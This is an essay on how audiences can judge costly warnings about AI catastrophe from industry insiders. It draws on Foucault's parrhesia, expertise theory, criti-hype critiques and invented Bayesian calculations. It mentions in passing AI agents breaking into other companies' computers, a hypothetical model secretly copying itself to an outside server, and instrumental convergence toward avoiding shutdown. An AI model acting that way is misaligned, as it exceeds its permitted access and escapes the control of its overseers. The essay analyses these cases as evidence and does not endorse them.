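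The sociologist Brian Wynne studied the episode, and Collins and Evans (2002) use it in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* to argue that certificates are a poor way to tell who is an expert. They refuse to call the farmers "lay experts" because a layperson is by definition not an expert. The farmers were experts through experience, and in some respects they knew more than the ministry's scientists.

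Collins and Evans define contributory expertise as the ability to add to a field's knowledge. Someone with interactional expertise can hold an informed conversation with a field's practitioners but cannot do their work. Referred expertise is experience of contributing to one field that helps in another, as when a physicist manages a project outside her specialism. Collins and Evans also think that scientists have no more authority than other citizens on subjects outside their specialisms.

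Experience alone does not make someone an expert, since a person may have great experience of lying in bed in the morning without being an expert at it. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's summary of their later scheme, says that experience is still a better criterion than credentials or a track record. Both of those exclude people like the farmers, who had no track record because they were new to the public debate. A new field may also have no track records to consult.

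This account suits AI companies, where researchers learn on the job much of what they know about training the largest models. Coxon's three years working on pretraining gave him contributory expertise in making models more capable, but at most referred expertise on whether the race would end in disaster, which also depended on governments, military planners and the behaviour of machines that did not yet exist. Nobody has contributory expertise in that question, so a listener should not expect any credential to settle it.

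### Forecasts, testimony and results

A warning about AI often mixes several modes of truth-telling. When Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything, he resembled a prophet in describing a future his readers could not see. Unlike a prophet, he spoke in his own name, and people who warn of extinction usually think it can be avoided. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the inhabitants repent and the city survives. An AI forecaster whose warning works may look as mistaken as Jonah, which is another reason track records are hard to use here.

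A report that a company skipped a test is testimony, which has no obvious place in Foucault's four modes. Goldman discusses a juror who must choose between two eyewitnesses and can find out whether each was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. We can similarly check whether an employee worked on the release and could see the test records. She does not need a doctorate or a talent for forecasting. Her courage is relevant because one of the juror's main worries is that a witness may be lying.

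A published result is the technician's work. If a researcher reports that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, others with access to the model can repeat the experiment. They do not need to know whether she risked anything by publishing it, and if they get the opposite result, her courage does not make her finding more credible.

Coxon's charge that the companies were behaving irresponsibly is a judgement of people's conduct, which is the parrhesiast's subject, and no experiment or eyewitness could settle it. He described executives who admitted their fear in private but chose milder words for the press. They come closer to Foucault's sage, who knows something but feels no obligation to say it.

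Readers who trust one part of such a warning can easily come to trust another. If the press confirmed that executives were privately afraid, Coxon would have proved a good witness, and many people would take his forecast more seriously. They should do so only to the extent that the executives' fear is informed.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton has nearly every credential an AI researcher can have. He worked for decades on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models, while much of the field thought they would never achieve much. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In May 2023, aged 75, he left Google after ten years and began to warn that AI might become more intelligent than people and take control from them.

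Hinton told *The New York Times* that a part of him regretted his life's work. Foucault allowed such self-criticism as a form of parrhesia, and Coxon's opening post contains none. But Hinton also wrote that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, and that Google had acted very responsibly. He did not criticise Google, the one listener with some power over him, and at his age and with his reputation he had little to fear from it. His departure was honest and probably useful, but it was hardly parrhesia towards Google.

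In 2024 Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The prize certified work that Hinton had begun in the 1980s, not his forecast, though many people who heard a Nobel laureate say that AI might wipe out humanity probably missed the distinction. Goldman treats credentials as evidence that other experts think someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts, but no field has an established method for predicting what machines cleverer than people would do.

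Goldman's other tests do not settle the matter either. Hinton shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, who also fears that AI could end in catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated. All three have the same credential, and the two-to-one majority is weak evidence because Hinton and Bengio are old friends who have discussed the subject for years. Hinton was right about neural networks when most of his colleagues were wrong. In 2016, however, he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and hospitals still needed them when the five years were up.

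At the Nobel banquet in December 2024, Hinton said that companies driven by short-term profits would not make safety their top priority. This was sharper than his criticism when he left Google, but by then he was retired and companies could do little to hurt him. The prize also gave him a larger audience and removed most of the remaining risk of speaking out.

### Whose frankness people hear

The day after Hinton's departure became public, a CNN interviewer asked him about earlier critics at Google, including Timnit Gebru. He replied that their concerns were less existentially serious than the possibility that AI would become more intelligent than people and take over. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former organiser of staff protests at Google, told *Fast Company* that it was disappointing to hear this from someone who had not shown up when Gebru and Margaret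 Mitchell were taking real risks. Hinton later told *Rolling Stone* that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention but that he still considered a takeover the greater threat.

Hinton and Whittaker were partly arguing about different things. Hinton was comparing the size of two dangers, and extinction would be worse than a biased search engine if both were equally likely. Whittaker was talking about who had been brave, and when. Hinton may have been right about the dangers and still have let his colleagues down. Their courage did not make their account of the risks more complete than his, but it gave them a claim to be heard, which he could have supported at little risk to himself.

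Gebru's exit from Google made international news, but the coverage was largely about a dispute between an employee and a company, whereas coverage of Hinton's departure was about the technology. In Athens, only citizens had the right of parrhesia. The equivalent standing today is informal and depends on titles, followers and whom journalists consider pioneers.

People further from the research have more trouble being heard. In May 2024, 97 data labellers and content moderators in Kenya wrote an open letter to President Joe Biden about their treatment by American technology companies. Workers like them had read and sorted violent and abusive text so that AI systems could learn to avoid it. They knew parts of this process that few engineers had seen first-hand. The Right to Warn letter, from current and former employees of AI companies, came out less than two weeks later and became far better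 known.

The Cumbrian farmers had a similar problem. Collins and Evans suggest that people who cannot speak a technical community's language should have a representative who can, and who will report their knowledge accurately. Collins and Evans also noticed that long dealings with the Sellafield authorities had taught the farmers which official statements to doubt. Employees and contractors of an AI company also learn which of its statements to doubt. This knowledge is useful even when they cannot judge the science, and no certificate would show that they have it.

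### Outside assessors and expert surveys

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of the testing organisation METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

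The assessors combine an insider's view with certified expertise. They could confirm or refute much of what a resigning researcher says about a company's tests, and unlike her, they can check again later. Because they do not depend on the company for promotion or shares, their support for an employee's claim would count for more than another employee's. But METR works at both companies, so if it reported the same problem at each, a flaw in its methods could affect both reports.

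Assessors' position also limits their frankness. A parrhesiast says everything, whereas an assessor accepts in advance that the company may remove some of what they write. A redaction may protect a trade secret, but readers who cannot see the missing passage have to take someone's word for that. The agreed scope matters at least as much, because it can keep a subject out of the report without any redaction. An audit is also not a natural place to write that a company's whole strategy is reckless.

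Assessors also face some risk. A company they angered might decline to renew their access, which would be a serious loss for an organisation that studies unreleased models. Foucault's minimal form of courage was the willingness to risk the relationship that made it possible to speak, and METR's staff may need some of it. If they published a damaging report knowing that they could lose their access, they would be technicians acting as parrhesiasts.

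Researchers who answer a survey anonymously can give their real opinion without the risk of offending an employer, so their answers may be a better guide to what ordinary researchers believe than their public statements. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2,778 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This makes it hard to dismiss the fear as peculiar to a few people who resigned.

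The percentages are much weaker evidence about the danger itself. Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and those who did had read many of the same books and articles. Publishing at an AI conference also shows contributory expertise in AI research, not expertise in catastrophe. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field reported on in 2025, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

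It is hard to tell from a survey whether learning about the arguments makes people worry or worried people read more about them. Both surveys also came before the break-ins of summer 2026, so they provide little evidence of how those events changed researchers' minds.

### Ross's objection

A company that admits assessors still helps decide what they may examine and what the public may read. In the 1970s Foucault would probably have started with that influence. In *Discipline and Punish* he argued that institutions such as prisons extend their power over people by producing knowledge about them. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* he rejected the idea that people free themselves by telling the truth about their desires, arguing that their confessions help doctors and officials manage them.

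Ross finds these earlier books hard to reconcile with the Berkeley lectures, in which truth is a good that only needs someone brave enough to say it. A reader of the earlier books would ask which institutions produced that truth and whom it served.

Ross offers a partial reconciliation. A person who endangers himself by speaking is not submitting lazily to authority, so parrhesia could be a way to criticise the kind of truth that authority produces. She thinks Foucault was less interested in knowledge here than in the will, because cowardice often keeps people from seeing what is in front of them. But she still asks how truth can have this positive value in ethics when it enforces authority in politics.

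Foucault began to answer this in the lecture where he described the four modes. Harcourt quotes him as saying it was "purely and simply a caricature" to present his work as reducing knowledge to power. He wanted to study how truth, power and the speaker affect one another, without reducing any of them to the others.

*The architectonic of Foucault's critique* (Lorenzini and Tiisala, 2023) develops this into a fuller reply. It starts from a 1978 lecture in which Foucault said that critique can question truth about its effects of power, and power about its discourses of truth. When people avow something about themselves to an authority, the authority can use it to govern them, so Foucault made avowal a target of critique. Parrhesia is a method of critique, because the speaker uses the truth to challenge the authority. Both acts burden speakers and bind them to their words. Avowal is difficult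 because it reveals something hidden or shameful, and it makes speakers more dependent on the listener. Parrhesia puts them in conflict with the listener and exposes them to the risk of his reaction.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his last months at OpenAI describes occasions for both parrhesia and avowal. His security memo to the board was parrhesia if he believed what it said. When company representatives later questioned him about his views and his team's loyalty, an honest answer would have been an avowal that helped them decide what to do with him. Because telling the truth served opposite purposes on the two occasions, Foucault could have admired the memo and distrusted the interview without contradicting himself.

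The reply successfully answers the charge of inconsistency, but it still leaves a large role for certified expertise. Lorenzini and Tiisala explain that Foucault did not deny that people can ask whether a claim is true. He thought the question had no particular importance for his kind of critique. But it was the most important question for the board that received Aschenbrenner's memo, and the board would have needed someone who knew about computer security to answer it.

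## How an audience can judge a costly warning

A board that receives a warning can question its author and bring in a security specialist. Most members of the public have only the warning itself, on a platform where anyone can post. The Athenians had a similar problem because any citizen could address their assembly, and a man with nothing useful to say could sound as frank as one who risked exile to tell the truth. Speech that seems frank but is ignorant, reckless or meant to please a crowd is called bad parrhesia.

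### Four speakers at the trial of Orestes

Foucault traced the problem to Euripides' play *Orestes* (408 BCE). Orestes has killed his mother to avenge his father, and an assembly in Argos debates what to do with him and his sister Electra. The herald Talthybius, who depends on powerful men, speaks ambiguously but in the end condemns Orestes. The warrior Diomedes proposes exile. An unnamed man, who cannot stop talking and relies on noise and arrogance, demands that the city stone them both. Finally, a farmer who works his own land and seldom comes to the marketplace says that Orestes deserves a crown, but the assembly votes for death.

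Euripides applies the word parrhesia to the loud man and calls it ignorant. Foucault took this as a sign that frankness and courage no longer seemed enough to reach the truth. A speaker also needed *mathesis*, or learning, which for the farmer probably meant the experience of running an estate and fighting for the city. Athens had no law that could determine who had this learning.

The listeners have a harder time judging the speakers than Foucault suggests, because the good speaker's advice is not obviously good. This speaker, a farmer, wants to honour a man for killing his mother, arguing that soldiers will not go to war if men who stay at home can seduce their wives. Euripides marks out the loud man largely by his manner and foreign origin. Foucault points out that these traits fit Cleophon, the leader of the party that wanted to continue the war with Sparta. Spectators who learned from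 the play to recognise a bad speaker may only have learned to distrust one side in Athenian politics.

Suffering harm for speaking is not a reliable sign either. In a story Foucault retells from Plutarch, King Antigonus of Macedon, who had lost an eye in battle, sent his chief cook to invite the sophist Theocritus to court. Theocritus accused the cook of wanting to serve him raw to the Cyclops, and the king had Theocritus put to death. Foucault refuses to call this parrhesia because a joke about a man's disfigurement and another man's job has no philosophical significance.

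Critics of Athenian democracy offered their own explanations for why bad speakers did well. An anonymous aristocrat, whom scholars call the Old Oligarch, thought the people deliberately let ignorant men speak because an ignorant man on their side was more useful than a wise opponent. Isocrates complained that Athenians chose sensible advisers for their private business but preferred drunks and fools in public affairs. The Old Oligarch's explanation is more troubling, because better information would not help an audience that knows a speaker is ignorant and likes him anyway.

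### Provocateurs who claim fearless speech

Two articles in the philosophy journal *Parrhesia* (2025) apply the Athenian problem to modern politics. John Carvalho compares the loud man of Argos with demagogues on social media, whose "fearless bluster" passes for free speech. They tell resentful followers what the followers want to be true, so correcting their claims has little effect.

Christopher Schwartz distinguishes three kinds of bad parrhesia. Reckless speakers disregard the harm they may do, and duplicitous ones act bold to hide their own power. Unjust speakers misjudge the people they attack, for example by treating someone with little power as an oppressor. He thinks Elon Musk confused free speech with fearless speech when he relaxed the rules on X, since a platform can let people say what they like without making them braver.

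Schwartz's main example of duplicity is the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, a rich man with a huge audience who presented himself as the ordinary person's defender against the elite. When he interviewed the rapper Kanye West in October 2022, he did not challenge West's defense of wearing a shirt with the white supremacist slogan "White Lives Matter". Schwartz thinks West took a serious risk and lost much of his standing, while Carlson risked little and gained attention. Like Theocritus, West suffered serious consequences for saying something that did not deserve trust.

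Listeners can ask whether an AI researcher has less power than the people he criticises, and whether he ever tells his own followers something they would rather not hear. Jacob Coxon clearly had less power than Anthropic, but many of his readers already disliked AI companies. Schwartz also allows that a bad parrhesiast's claims may be accurate, so even judging the speaker confidently does not settle whether the warning is true.

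### The criti-hype charge

Some critics think that alarming talk about AI helps the companies it seems to attack. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term criti-hype for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Anyone who attacks a product for being too powerful has accepted its maker's claim that it works. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) cites Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that emotion recognition software would help governments spot dissidents in public with great accuracy. A law based on that fear would not protect job applicants whom the same software misjudges.

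In the most persuasive version of the charge, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon from inside Anthropic, believe what they say. But a machine that could kill everyone sounds like the most important machine ever built, and so worth an enormous investment. The danger also gives conscientious people a reason to build it before reckless ones do. Seymour points out that such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015.

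*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists several ways that talk of extinction benefits technology companies. It makes their products seem sophisticated and gives their executives a leading role in discussions about regulation. It also draws lawmakers' attention to machines that do not exist yet, and away from low pay, privacy and stolen data. Academics and campaigners can therefore serve corporate interests without meaning to. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls such fears "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems.

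The suspicion grew stronger because Coxon's thread appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's support for Coxon as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of disaster impress investors, and that the companies' effect on the environment is the greater threat. Tenbarge (2026) added in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* that such predictions help the industry influence regulation and terrify the public. Bode (2026) wrote in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the predictions also distance executives from their own bad decisions. In October, a business magazine repeated the charge in the headline of Serazio (2026), *AI might “kill us all.” That’s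 still a savvy sales pitch*.

Coxon gave Mills the usual reply, that he left before his equity vested. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks this protects Coxon from the criticism that he stands to make millions from the listing. It is a good answer to anyone who calls him a salesman. But it does not answer Seymour, who never doubted his sincerity, because an advertisement can work even if the person who delivers it earns nothing.

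Coxon's proposals are a better answer to Seymour's charge. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria everyone else loses*, which is hostile to him, summarises his pitch as regulation at home and abroad and slower AI innovation. Investors in AI companies are paying largely for models that do not exist yet, so a campaign to delay those models would be a strange way to raise the share price. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, suspects that regulation favours established companies, and it can, because smaller rivals struggle to pay for compliance. But a limit on how capable models may become would fall mainly on the leading companies. Seymour's charge therefore fits Coxon much less well than it fits an executive who says that AI is terrifying and that his careful company must build it first.

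Alarm does not serve all of the industry's interests, either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, dismissing much of the talk about existential risk as speculative and saying that current problems deserved full attention. If fear of extinction reliably helped sell AI, he would have had less reason to play it down. Coxon also wrote that executives soften their fears in public, which would make little commercial sense if those fears attracted investors.

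The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call worries about AI a corporate publicity stunt, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said the worries are decades old and so predate OpenAI and Anthropic, but he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate the risks to promote their products. His point about the worries' age refutes the claim, in the subtitle of Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, that the industry itself imposed the extinction story, though a company can still profit from a story it did not invent.

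Some of the critics' technical claims are weak. Seymour argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that people who give the warnings mistake a description of its behaviour for a cause. Even if he is right about goals, OpenAI's agents broke into other people's computers in the summer of 2026. Bode says Coxon believes software has become sentient, but the resignation thread was about what AI systems would be able to do, which does not require sentience. Jones says there is no evidence that AI is improving itself, but Dario Amodei had written a month earlier that AI systems increasingly helped build their successors at Anthropic. Jones himself thinks rogue AI could build biological weapons, so he disagrees with Coxon less than his tone suggests.

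People who call a warning criti-hype are claiming that it benefits a company. The warning can raise the share price and still be true, just as a drug company can profit from an accurate warning about a disease.

### What an insider can attest to

Coxon's thread mixes things he could have seen or heard with things that he, like everyone else, could only estimate.

| Claim | What Coxon could know | What could check it |
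|---|---|---|
| Executives admit fears in private that they soften in public | What people said in his presence | Other people who were there |
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone | The views of colleagues he talked to | An anonymous survey of all staff |
| The companies are acting irresponsibly | Decisions he saw, which he then judged | Internal records, for the decisions but not the judgement |
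| AI systems will soon be able to hack anything | How quickly recent models had improved | Tests of later models |
| AI could kill everyone by 2030 | No direct observation | Nothing conclusive in advance |

The second claim is about "the people building AI," who number many thousands. Coxon can testify only about the colleagues he talked to, and someone who worries about extinction probably has more worried friends than most AI developers do.

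He based his forecasts on evidence that was already public. "We have all witnessed the progress in each of these domains," he wrote in a post quoted by The South First's *AI could kill us all by the end of the decade*. To judge the forecasts, his readers needed a good argument about where the progress was leading more than they needed a witness.

Forlini complained that Coxon supplied no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning sign, and named no project that anyone could shut down. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, since he revealed only public information about the practices that worried him. Coxon may have had no examples to give, since he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. But a researcher who has documents takes a greater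 legal risk by posting them than by posting an opinion, so public critics have a legal reason to be vague.

Forlini also sees an advantage in the lack of detail, because it may encourage other researchers to speak without feeling that they must prove everything. She may be right, but a listener can learn less from each warning when warnings are easier to issue.

### How much a sacrifice adds

Some simple calculations help to show what a costly warning is worth. **All the numbers in them are invented.**

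Suppose 200 insiders say publicly that AI may cause a catastrophe, and half of them believe it. Of the 100 sincere speakers, 20 would give up their shares to issue the warning, but only 2 of the 100 insincere ones would. Of the 22 people who make the sacrifice, 20 are sincere, so a speaker who makes it is about 91 per cent likely to be sincere, up from 50 per cent.

The result assumes that sincere speakers are ten times as likely as insincere ones to give up shares. The prospect of fame reduces that ratio, because an insincere person may also give them up to become famous. If sincere speakers were only three times as likely to do so, the figure would be 75 per cent.

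Now suppose that the speaker is certainly sincere, and the question is whether AI really is that dangerous. A listener starts by giving this a 10 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Sincere insiders come to believe in the danger twice as often when it is real as when it is not. As with Alvin Goldman's experts, the listener should double the odds:

1/9 × 2 = 2/9, or a probability of about 18 per cent

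The insiders' belief is weak evidence for the listener because many of them would hold it even if it were false. Some were worried before they joined the company, and many have read the same essays. They have all watched models improve quickly, which would happen whether or not AI eventually led to disaster.

Together, the two results imply that if an insincere warning carries no information, a listener who is 50 per cent sure that the speaker is sincere should put the danger at about 14 per cent. A listener who is 91 per cent sure should put it at about 17 per cent. The sacrifice greatly improves the speaker's credibility but raises the estimate of the danger by only about three percentage points.

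A sacrifice makes a much bigger difference when the warning is testimony about a specific event. Suppose an insider reports that a model secretly copied itself to an outside server, and that this is 20 times as likely to happen if the danger is real. A listener who is certain the report is honest should raise their estimate that the danger is real from 10 per cent to about 69 per cent. A listener who is only 50 per cent sure should raise it to about 39 per cent, and one who is 91 per cent sure to about 64 per cent. A sacrifice that moves the listener from 50 to 91 per cent sure therefore raises the estimate by about 25 points. This makes a researcher's courage more useful to an audience when she reports something that she saw and others did not than when she gives her opinion of the future.

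### One alarm among 5,000 employees

Even a perfectly safe company will have some employees who think it is dangerous. Suppose it has 5,000 employees, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of issuing a false alarm in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 per cent, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 99 per cent.

Learning that somebody has resigned with a warning is then almost no help to the listener. Even if a dangerous company were certain to produce an alarm, hearing about one would raise the listener's 10 per cent estimate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The number of alarms is more informative. This safe company would produce about five a year on average, and twelve or more in only about one year out of 180.

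This assumes that employees raise the alarm independently, which is unrealistic because they work together, read the same forums and notice what happens to colleagues who speak out. Suppose that nobody issues a false alarm in nine years out of ten, but that in the other year a rumour or a misunderstood incident raises everyone's chance to 1 per cent. The average chance is still 0.1 per cent, but the safe company now produces about 50 false alarms in the bad year. Twelve or more false alarms therefore occur in one year out of ten, which makes a large number of warnings far weaker evidence of danger.

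September 2026 looked more like the second case. TNW's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* places Coxon alongside Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and says that the scale of the reaction was new but the argument was not. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when more senior people said something similar. When many people repeat one argument, a listener should focus more on assessing the argument than on counting its supporters.

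People may also become alarmed together because something alarming has happened, in which case the event itself is the best evidence. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a separate company that could contradict OpenAI's account if it were false. Someone who suspects that stories of rogue AI are publicity should find confirmation from Hugging Face more convincing than another hundred signatures from AI companies.

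Employees' decisions to stay silent may not be independent either. If every employee has unvested shares and the same confidentiality agreement, they may all keep quiet for the same reasons. OpenAI's old exit agreement probably prevented some accurate warnings, so a small number of warnings does not show that a company is safe.

### Who speaks and who is heard

The people who speak publicly are an unrepresentative sample of those who know. Honest employees with the same information will disagree about the risk, and those who resign over it will mostly be the more alarmed ones. If 5,000 people guess the number of beans in a jar, the highest guess is a poor estimate, even if it is sincere. Colleagues who think the danger is tolerable have little reason to say so publicly, and few reporters would contact them if they did.

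Audiences then select again by sharing the most frightening posts. It would be better for an outside body to survey every employee anonymously about what they have seen and what they expect, and to publish all the answers. Employees who own shares might still understate the risk, but the survey would at least include people who don't want to become famous.

Jones worries that repeated false alarms leave the public unable to tell a real catastrophe from publicity for a share sale. This is a drawback of making warnings less risky for the speaker. But the villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, who rightly stopped trusting him, also mistakenly took his lies as evidence that there were no wolves.

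How much evidence an audience needs also depends on the decision it faces. Asking outside assessors to examine a company's records imposes little burden, so even a vague warning from one employee may justify it. A ban on improving AI models would impose a much greater burden. Many people would still think a 10 per cent chance of extinction was reason enough for a ban, but their case rests mainly on an estimate they already held before anyone resigned.
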